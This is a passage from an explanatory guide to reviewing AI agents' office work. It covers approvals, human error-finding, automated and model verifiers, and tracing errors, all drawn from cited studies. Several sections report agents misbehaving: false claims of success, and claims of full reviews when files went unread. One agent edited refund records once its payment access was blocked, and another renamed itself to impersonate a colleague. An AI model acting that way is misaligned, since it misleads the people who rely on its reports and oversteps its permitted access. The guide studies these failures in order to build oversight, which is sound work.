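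Students were more trusting when the agent checked which version of a graded assignment to submit, even though the stakes were also high. Trust averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval only 2.40, because the students could verify the answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email drew more distrust because it was both irreversible and visible to other people, but they caution that the two tasks also differed in other ways. The email also received the lowest rating for success (3.70), so its quality may explain some of the distrust.

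### Where to place approvals

The earlier rule for questions, ask if p × L > c, needs one more term for approvals, because a reviewer may look at a mistake and not notice it:

require approval if p × q × L > c

The new term, q, is the chance that the reviewer notices an error, and c is now the cost of the review. For a batch, p is the expected number of errors. With the figures above, interrupting the worker to approve a single bill costs €3 and prevents an expected loss of €0.82 (0.02 × 0.136 × €300), while the batch review costs €6 and prevents an expected loss of €144.

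Reversibility lowers L, because the only loss from a mistake that someone can still correct is what it takes to correct it. The chance of noticing, q, depends on what the reviewer can see. A worker who sees only "Release 40 payments, total €61,480?" can't tell that the agent has picked the wrong Hartmann, so requiring a click would add almost no protection, however large the payment. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 73 experienced agent users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, q is often lowest where L is highest, and the office should improve what the reviewer sees before it adds another approval.

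| Action | What the reviewer needs to see | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft bill | Nothing yet | None |
| Email a supplier | Recipient, full text and attachments | Each email |
| Release payments | Supplier, amount, bank account and invoice for each payment, and the total in the register | One for the batch |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Confirmation from the supplier, obtained separately | None, because a person makes the change |

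An early check can also be worth its cost when one mistake, such as the wrong kind of date in the earlier example, would affect the whole folder. With the same figures, pausing after three bills costs €3 and saves an expected €4.44 in corrections, provided the worker is sure to notice the mistake.

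## How well people find errors in finished work

The argument for one batch review over forty approvals assumed that the worker finds 60% of the errors in a finished batch. That figure was invented, and two experiments from 2026 suggest it is too high. Reviewers recognized about 54% of the wrong answers in one experiment and fixed 39% of the hidden defects in the other. They were often confident about work they had wrongly accepted.

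### When the agent's report is wrong

The quickest way to check a run is to read the agent's report of it, but the report may be false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology firm. In the first study, one participant had the agent put a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

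Mittal and colleagues use the term "execution misrepresentation" for cases where an agent's report of its actions doesn't match what it did. It is one of 23 categories in their taxonomy, which they built from 163,487 Reddit posts. The posts contained 6,623 descriptions of failures, of which 679 (10.3%) fell into this category. In a scenario based on such posts, an agent says it has created one file and updated three others. The new file is empty and the other three are unchanged, but the agent keeps insisting that the edits went through.

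The 10.3% doesn't measure how common false reports are. The count includes a failure only if a user noticed it and chose to post about it in one of eight communities, many devoted to programming. Nobody knows how many successful runs went unmentioned. A language model sorted the posts, and in a test against human annotators it missed about a third of the failures.

Mittal and colleagues compared the posts with their survey, in which the 73 users read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a type of failure appeared in the posts had almost no relation to what share of users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order). For example, cases where an agent gave in to a user's mistaken opinion made up 1.4% of the failures in the posts, but 15 of the 17 people asked about this had experienced it.

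Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, comparing each claim with the record of the agent's work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agents had often done real work as well. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. After a user objected to a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three further messages and about six minutes of the agent's time (the means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes).

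Customer-service tests are closer to office work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined runs that failed a programmed check of the final state. Agents had signalled success in 45% of the failed runs in a simulated airline system and 48% in a simulated retail system. Across the whole test, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model. Because these are shares of failed runs, an agent that fails less often gives fewer false reports even if its share stays the same.

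An agent may also skip part of a folder without mentioning it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a collection. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. When the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% when it had opened every file.

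Smyth and colleagues made these tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all tasks. Forty short invoices are easier to get through than a large body of code. They are also easier to count, so the worker can check that the agent has entered them all instead of relying on its report.

### How many errors reviewers find

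Reviewers miss many errors even when they look beyond the final report. In the first Magentic-UI study, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

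In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linking to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest. Each kind of summary covered different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

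In the third study, a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary interface for four answers and a new one for the other four. The new interface listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant steps and screenshots. The table gives the results with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

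| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when the participant recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the participant missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Counts calculated from the published averages show no improvement in finding errors. Participants recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Both extra correct judgements were about right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary interface.

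Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the intervals for accuracy and time both include zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is the clearest of the three results, though only slightly. The green ticks beside the requirements may explain it. The researchers added these by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

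In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people who could also run and correct the agent's work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed some automatic checks in another two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

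Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 after a defect they had fixed and 4.12 after one they had missed, so it was almost useless for identifying misses. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 after a fix and 3.49 after a miss. They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

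### Checks that would look the same either way

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can take sensible steps and still read the wrong number in one of them, so sensible steps are only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

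| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| The check concerned a specific risk in this task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the evidence | 30 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two further defects without a targeted check. Laziness explains few of the misses, since participants did some extra checking in all but six tasks. But in 34 of the 43 misses, they never produced evidence of the defect. In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

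In one task, which was close to bookkeeping, the agent had to add up each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer has to think of that test or find the error by reading the code.

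The value of a check therefore depends on how often faulty work would pass it. If correct work always passes, the chance that work is faulty after it has passed is:

P(faulty | passed) = P(faulty) × P(pass | faulty) / [P(faulty) × P(pass | faulty) + P(correct)]

If accuracy is 98% per invoice, the figure invented earlier, and errors are independent, about 55% of batches contain a mistake. Suppose the agent reports success after every correct batch and after 80% of the faulty ones. A batch reported as successful then still has about a 50% chance of containing a mistake. If the worker instead compares the entries with the invoices, and only 10% of faulty batches pass this check, the chance of a mistake in a batch that passes is about 11%.

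### What carries over from programming to invoices

Knowledge of the subject helped reviewers. Self-described Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, self-described intermediate programmers 39.1%, and self-described advanced programmers 57.1%. The groups had only 6, 23 and 7 members, so these figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the invoices, the equivalent knowledge is probably bookkeeping, because a bookkeeper knows that a credit note reduces what the firm owes and will look for that case.

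A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If office workers behave the same way, someone who finds a wrong amount will check the next batch more closely, then relax again after a correct one.

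Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Between the rounds, they had learned which of their first three solutions were wrong. Practice may also have helped. An office can give reviewers the same kind of feedback by telling them about errors found later, such as a missing payment that a supplier complains about.

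The percentages don't transfer to office software. The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the billing task, so the average depends on which defects the researchers chose. Reviewing invoices is easier than reviewing code in that the worker can check every entry against a source document and doesn't need to invent a test. But it is harder in that a worker who meets an error once every few months has less reason to stay alert than the programmers did, with defects in four of their six tasks.

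### Failures that are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues found that users consider the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Across 23 categories of failure, severity and ease of noticing had a rank correlation of −0.61. The finding rests on ratings from 14 to 17 people per category.

Part of this relation may come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. A category of failure that few people had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as more serious and harder to notice. It's also possible that few people report experiencing a failure because it is hard to notice, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

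Several of the categories would matter for the invoices:

| Category | Share of failures in the posts | Example in the invoice job | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction | 13.0% | The agent enters a disputed invoice | The office's list of disputed invoices |
| Falsely reporting an action | 10.3% | The agent reports 40 bills but saved 39 | A count in the accounting program |
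| Doing work outside the task | 7.5% | The agent edits a supplier's record | The program's change log |
| Stopping early | 4.5% | The agent leaves out the last ten files | A count of the files |
| Acting without asking | 4.2% | The agent ignores a changed bank account | The account number on the invoice |
| Misreporting the state of the system | 3.2% | The agent leaves out an invoice as "already entered" when it isn't | A search for the invoice number |

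The agent's report might not show any of these, but each has a simple check. Some of the surveyed users had made such checks a habit. One programmer now always reviews the list of changed lines before accepting the work, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Sometimes checking the application is not enough, because the agent can change its records. In another scenario from the survey, an agent was issuing refunds through a payment service. The company changed its access keys, the service began to reject the agent's requests, and the agent edited the refund records in the database instead. The user discovered only in a routine audit that customers had not received the refunds listed there. A language model wrote the scenario from real posts, so it is not a documented case, but it illustrates why someone should also compare the ledger with the bank statement after payments go out.

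### A review procedure for the 40 invoices

The worker can plan the review before the run, by asking of each likely error what would look different if the agent had made it. For the invoice job, this leads to the following steps:

1. Open the accounting program before reading the agent's report. Filter for bills that the agent's account created in this run and count them. Together with the invoices left out, they should come to 40.
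2. Compare the program's total with the register of incoming invoices, first for the whole batch and then for each supplier.
3. Compare the supplier, amount and bank account on every draft payment with the invoice itself.
4. Check every field of the unusual invoices, such as those from suppliers with similar names, those with foreign date formats or no due date, and the largest ones. Also check the agent's reason for each invoice it left out.
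5. Pick ten of the remaining invoices at random and compare the due date, account and tax code with the document.
6. Look in the program's log for anything the agent changed besides new bills and draft payments.

The first step catches any invoice that the agent never entered, which a review of the draft payments alone would miss. The worker also forms a view of the batch before reading the agent's report. None of the studies tested this order, but it follows from the effect of the green ticks, if the ticks were what raised participants' confidence.

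Totals by supplier can reveal an error that doesn't change the overall total. Suppose invoice 17, for €1,890, belongs to Hartmann GmbH, but the agent has entered it under Hartmann Logistik GmbH. The batch total is still €61,480, but the total for Hartmann GmbH is €1,890 too low and the total for Hartmann Logistik GmbH is €1,890 too high. This check works only if a person recorded the correct supplier in the register when the invoice arrived. If the totals differ by a multiple of nine, as with the earlier difference of €90, the agent may have swapped two digits.

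The random sample serves a different purpose from the check of unusual invoices. If d of the 40 bills are wrong and the worker checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong bill is 1 − C(40 − d, n) / C(40, n), provided the worker recognizes any error on sight.

| Bills checked | 1 wrong bill | 4 wrong bills | 10 wrong bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 28% | 59% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 96% |
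| 20 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of ten of the 40 invoices will probably reveal a mistake that affects a quarter of them, such as a misread date format on all foreign invoices, but it would probably miss a single wrong invoice. To have a 95% chance of finding that one, the worker would have to check 38 invoices, so it makes more sense to check the ones most likely to go wrong.

The whole procedure might take 20 minutes, compared with ten for checking the draft payments alone. At the earlier rate of €0.60 a minute, the extra ten minutes cost €6. The expected loss from errors in an unchecked batch was €240, so the extra steps cover their cost if they prevent at least another 2.5% of that loss. A program could do some of the comparisons, especially the counts and totals.

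The worker should release the payments only when every step has come out right, however confident they feel, because confidence was a poor guide in both experiments. If the sample contains a wrong due date, the worker should correct it and check the due date on all 40 bills, because the agent may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

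## Checking the result with programs and other models

Several steps in the 20-minute invoice review, such as counting bills and comparing totals, are easier for a computer than for a person. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a run achieved what the user asked for. Some verifiers compare the application's data before and after the run, some check the data against conditions it must meet to be correct, and some use a language model to judge the run from screenshots and logs.

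### Comparing the data before and after

To find side effects, which are changes outside the requested result, the worker can export the accounting program's data before and after the run and have a program list every difference. For the invoice job, the list should contain only new bills and draft payments. If the agent also changed a supplier's address, that change will be on the list even if nobody thought to look for it.

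Checking the device's stored data can also reveal when an agent has done more than the user asked. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recorded three video clips when the user wanted one, then reported success. A model that saw the final screen accepted the run, as did an automatically written test. The paper's verifier, also called VeriCUA, rejected the run after reading the phone's media store.

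If the correct result is already known, a program can instead compare the final data with it. The customer-service test tau-bench computes a short fingerprint of the final database and compares it with the fingerprint of a correct one, as *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes. Any difference fails the run. The worker can do the same with the practice folder, but not with the November invoices, because nobody has the correct entries for those yet.

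Without a correct version to check against, the comparison shows that the agent added a bill for €1,980 but not that the invoice is for €1,890. It also misses anything outside the export, such as an email to a supplier. If colleagues use the program during the run, their changes appear on the list too, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

### Testing conditions

A program can also test whether the new data meets conditions such as these:

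- The bills and the omitted invoices come to the register's total, overall and for each supplier.
- No supplier has two bills with the same invoice number.
- Each new bill has exactly one draft payment, for the same amount.
- The bank account on each payment matches the supplier's record.

The program can test every bill in seconds, but it finds only the errors that someone wrote a condition for. None of these conditions would detect a wrong tax code. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A test that checks only the stops will also accept a driving route. Tests can be too strict as well, for example by rejecting a correct document because of a harmless formatting difference.

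A language model can write the tests, but it may lack information about where an application keeps its data. On a set of scientific programs, tests that a model wrote without inspecting the application accepted 21.7% of failed runs. VeriCUA, which inspects the application before choosing its checks, accepted 5.4%.

### When a benchmark's test is wrong

Mistakes in tests like these distort published success rates. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task correctly but the test rejected the result. In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

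Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were recorded by mistake (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Tests rejected valid work in 5 of 23 runs on WebArena, which often compares the text of an answer, and in none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks fields in business records. An accounting program's records are more like WorkArena's, although zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of about 12%.

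Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often tests pass bad work. Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check of every Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that the OSWorld-Verified tests had passed. The paper reports no false passes among these, but about 35 good runs that the tests had failed. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web runs. The experts rejected about 16% of the runs that the benchmarks' own tests had passed, and the tests had rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

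Benchmark scores therefore probably understate agents' abilities more often than they overstate them. If an agent scores 80% and a tenth of its recorded failures are really successes, its true success rate is 82%. That difference hardly matters to an office choosing an agent, but it matters more when comparing agents near the top of a leaderboard.

### Having a model judge the run

A language model can judge a run that nobody has written a test for, and qualities that are hard to express as a condition, such as whether an email is appropriate. But it has only the screenshots and logs as evidence. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, describes an agent that correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB. The screen didn't show the file size, so the judge had no evidence that the agent had succeeded.

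The log poses another problem, because the agent wrote part of it. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. The judges normally saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. Changing the number of screenshots barely affected accuracy. Removing all the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

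The agent's text helps judges on average, but it also makes them easy to mislead when a failed run ends with a confident claim of success. In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. In one spreadsheet run, several judges accepted a plausible formula in a saved file, even though it returned zero and the figures it used were not zero. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered the judges' performance by only 1.8 points, so an office could leave out the reasoning without losing much.

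Long runs are harder to judge. When the researchers applied eight judges to OSWorld runs, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The last five screenshots would show even less of the work in a 300-step invoice run.

### How accurate model verifiers are

The table lists the newest measurements first. The tests use different runs and labels, so small differences between rows mean little.

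| Verifier and test | Runs | Failed runs accepted | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA on OSWorld, October 2026 | 361 | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSReward, July 2026 | 1,019 | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSReward's hard cases | 284 | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Universal Verifier on Microsoft's runs, April 2026 | 140 | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier on Browserbase's runs, April 2026 | 106 | 8% | 31% |
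| GLM-4.5V on CUARewardBench, October 2025 | 272 | 16.5% | 23.0% |

VeriCUA combines all three kinds of check. It lists the task's requirements, then looks for evidence on the screen and in files and databases. It may use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but not as proof. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict, which counts as a rejection in the table. On OSWorld, it gave a verdict on 78% of runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. A model that saw only the final screenshot accepted 27.9% of the failed runs, about twice as many as VeriCUA.

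VeriCUA may wrongly accept fewer failed runs than its OSWorld results indicate. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false acceptances there to mistakes in the official test. Without those 18, it would have accepted about 5% of failed runs. On a set of Android tasks, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs from the screen alone and on 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no additional false acceptances.

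Microsoft's Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run but rejects almost a third of good ones. It writes its criteria before it sees the run, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). It then matches screenshots from the whole run to each criterion, and checks separately for side effects, such as an agent buying a warranty along with the product. It agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.58 against 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

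People who saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. This suggests that a verifier can help reviewers find errors they missed, although some reviewers may simply have deferred to it.

Older results were worse. In the tests by Lù and colleagues, at least 30% of the runs that each model judge accepted were failures.

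### Why most flags can be false

Even a fairly accurate verifier produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a verifier examines each of the 40 bills, catches 80% of the wrong ones and also flags 5% of the right ones (invented figures). At 98% accuracy per invoice, an average of 0.8 bills are wrong and 39.2 are right:

- Real errors flagged: 0.8 × 80% = 0.64
- Right bills flagged: 39.2 × 5% = 1.96
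- Errors left: 0.8 × 20% = 0.16

The worker gets about 2.6 flags per batch, and about a quarter of them are real errors. Checking them all is still worthwhile, because at two minutes per flag and the earlier rate of €0.60 a minute, it costs only about €3. If the worker recognizes every real error flagged, the expected loss falls from €240 to €48. If errors are also independent, the chance that the batch still contains a mistake falls from 55% to about 15%.

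The share of real flags depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes:

| Wrong bills | Flags per batch | Share of flags that are real | Errors left per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 64% | 0.8 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 25% | 0.16 |
| 0.2% | 2.1 | 3% | 0.016 |

A better agent therefore makes the same verifier more tiresome to use. After dozens of false alarms, the worker may dismiss a real one. Lù and colleagues found a similar problem in detecting side effects, which were rare in their runs. A judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs that had side effects, but only about 7% of its flags were correct.

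Reducing false flags makes each flag much more likely to mark a real error. If the verifier flagged 1% of correct bills instead of 5%, 62% of its flags would be real at the original error rate. Tests for duplicates or mismatched bank accounts should rarely flag a correct bill, so the office should use them wherever it can and use a model only for the remaining questions.

### When the verifier repeats the agent's mistake

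A second verifier may not catch the errors that the first one misses. Two verifiers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors.

A verifier can repeat the agent's mistake if it uses the same model, relies on the same evidence or interprets the instruction the same way. If both use the same model, both might misread the same smudged digit. A verifier that takes its amounts from the agent's log will repeat any misreading there. And if the agent and the verifier both take 03/04 to mean 3 April, they will agree on the wrong date for an American invoice, even if they come from different companies.

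OSReward provides evidence that model judges often fail on the same runs. If three judges were each 89.5% accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would be about 97% accurate. In practice, a vote among the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

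Requiring judges to be unanimous works better than a majority vote if someone can deal with the undecided cases. In CUARewardBench, the best single judge was right about 82.9% of the runs it accepted. When three judges built from two models all had to agree, 89.8% of acceptances and 93.3% of rejections were correct. This left 94 of the 272 runs undecided, a figure calculated from the published rates.

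Choosing a judge from another company seems to help only a little. In OSReward, agreement between judges averaged a kappa of 0.731 within model families and 0.709 across them. The VeriCUA experiments also offer some support for using the agent's own model as the judge. With both the agent and the verifier running on Gemini 3 Flash, the verifier rejected about 80% of the agent's false claims of success. On recorded web runs, it judged 83.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs correctly and 79.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so it was no worse at judging its own model. Differences in the tasks and success rates may explain that gap, and a different model might have caught some of the 20% of false claims that the verifier missed.

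Switching to a stronger model also has drawbacks. When Rosset and colleagues moved an older judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of Microsoft's failed runs it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

For the invoices, the office would therefore do better to start with separate evidence than with a different model. It can have a model read each invoice file without seeing the agent's entries or report, and write down the supplier's tax number, the amount, the due date and the bank account. A program then compares these with the data in the accounting program, and the worker checks every difference and every field the model couldn't read. The worker should write the conditions themselves, including how to read foreign dates, and give the verifier a read-only account.

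The worker can measure this verifier's accuracy by planting errors, such as a wrong Hartmann, two swapped digits and an old bank account, among the correct entries in the practice folder. By the rule for trial runs, a verifier that catches all ten planted errors could still miss about 26% of similar errors. The number of correct entries it flags shows how many false alarms to expect.

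## Tracing an error to its cause

Suppose the €1,890 for invoice 17 has gone to Hartmann Logistik GmbH instead of Hartmann GmbH, which is now asking for its money. A verifier could have shown that the payment was wrong, but not why. To prevent a repeat, the office has to find the decision or component that caused the error. This is called attribution, and it is separate from deciding who bears the loss.

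| Possible cause | How it could have led to this payment | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It didn't mention comparing tax numbers | Add the missing sentence |
| Source document | The scan cut off the tax number | Supply a complete copy |
| Model's reading of the screen | The agent took one supplier's line for the other's | Enlarge the window or use another model |
| Model's plan | The agent had the rule about tax numbers but skipped the comparison | Use another model |
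| Harness fault | The harness gave the model an outdated screenshot | Use another version of the harness |
| Changed application | An update re-sorted the supplier list during the run | Use the earlier version of the program |
| Hostile text | The invoice contained a prompt injection | Remove the text |
| Reviewer's approval | The worker released a batch that showed only the total | Show a colleague the same screen |

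Wrong plans were the most common cause of failure in the closest available study, *CUADebug* (2026). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had people trace 204 failed runs on OSWorld tasks to their causes. In 110 runs (54%), the agent chose or followed a wrong plan, for example by dropping a constraint. It misread the screen in 36 runs and clicked or typed incorrectly in 25. The program, a tool or the test set-up was at fault in 13, and the other 20 fitted none of these categories. The agents used older models, and OSWorld has no attackers or reviewers, so an office would see a different mix of causes.

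Harness faults are easy to mistake for the agent's errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw logs of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which people had labelled the faulty agent and step. In 26 of 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that directed the others. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labellers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

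An error can also have several causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician accepts it. No single part seems to have failed. In experiments reported in *VERSE* (2026), inserting two faults at once turned 81% of successful runs into failures, more than either fault did alone. Similarly, a cut-off tax number might cause harm only if the instruction also fails to cover that case.

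### The first wrong step, the point of no return and the missing safeguard

Suppose the agent selected the wrong Hartmann at action 141, the worker released the batch that afternoon, and the bank sent the money at five o'clock. Action 141 is the first wrong step. The point of no return is five o'clock, because until then the worker could have cancelled the payment. The missing safeguard is a check between those two points that would have caught the error, such as comparing the totals for each supplier. A better instruction might prevent the first wrong step, but the check would catch the same error even if it had a different cause.

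*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the point of no return in programming agents' failed runs. The researchers restarted an agent many times from the recorded states of a failed run to estimate its chance of succeeding from each state. They placed the point of no return at the first step after which this chance stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. This took an average of 331 restarts per failure, across 47 failures.

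In 17 of the 47 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually, so no single step was the cause. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. For the invoice, this suggests checking the steps before the click on the wrong supplier, because the agent may have settled on the wrong Hartmann while reading the supplier list.

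Wang and colleagues also looked for missing safeguards in 95 failed runs. In 68 (72%), there was evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A separate model that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of all the runs. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the plan itself was wrong and the agent would have repeated it. Claude made these judgements when it annotated the runs, and the researchers didn't rerun any of them with the safeguards in place.

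### What the action record should contain

The worker can tell these explanations apart only if someone stored the right information during the run.

| What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact instruction and any later messages | Whether the agent had the rule it broke |
| Versions and settings of the model, harness and application | What changed since the last correct batch |
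| Every screenshot, file and reply, as the model received it | Whether the document was unclear or the model misread it |
| Every action, with its time and result | Whether the agent chose wrongly or the software carried out a correct choice wrongly |
| The account used and the number of the run | Who or what made the change |
| Each approval, with the reviewer's name and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
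| The application's data before and after | What changed, and the starting point for a rerun |

The words "as the model received it" matter because a harness may shrink a screenshot or shorten a long document before passing it on. A scan that is legible in the original may be illegible in the model's copy. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a test of failure attribution, found that complete records improved accuracy by up to 76.5% over partial ones, and concluded that missing inputs hide many causes. Pan and colleagues add that an office should document every change of instruction, model or tool.

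The harness should write this record where the agent's account can't edit it. The record will contain bank details and other people's data, so the office also has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept. Even a complete record doesn't explain an error by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, which shows only where someone detected the problem.

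### Whose name is in the application's log

An accounting program records which account is logged in, not who or what is moving the mouse. If the agent works in a window where the worker has logged in, the log will show the worker's name after "bill created by". Nobody could tell from that log whether the worker or the agent chose the wrong Hartmann. The harness's record might show which one did, if its times match the program's.

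A separate account for the agent solves most of this problem, but if five colleagues share it, the log doesn't show who gave the instruction. A delegated credential can record both the agent and the worker it acts for. It is an access token that also specifies what the agent may do and when the token expires. The office can cancel it without changing the worker's password. But the accounting program has to support such tokens and store both names. If it doesn't, the office can give each run a number and write it in the bill's notes field.

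The log should identify accounts by a fixed number as well as a display name. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns without an answer. In a log with only display names, the agent's later messages would appear to come from Alex Turner.

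### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The quickest way to investigate is to ask the agent why it chose Hartmann Logistik. It will probably give a fluent answer, such as that the address matched, but it generates that answer afterwards from the record of the run, so the answer can be plausible without describing what produced the choice. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because it can't have been invented afterwards to justify the choice. Pan and colleagues point out that such reasoning can still be unfaithful to the process behind the answer, even when the answer is right.

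Zhang and colleagues tested in *CUADebug* whether explanations helped an agent recover. They restarted 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet shortly before the error and gave the agent different diagnoses:

| Diagnosis given to the agent | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| The agent's own | 15.3% |
| Another model's (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 28.5% |
| A person's | 31.9% |

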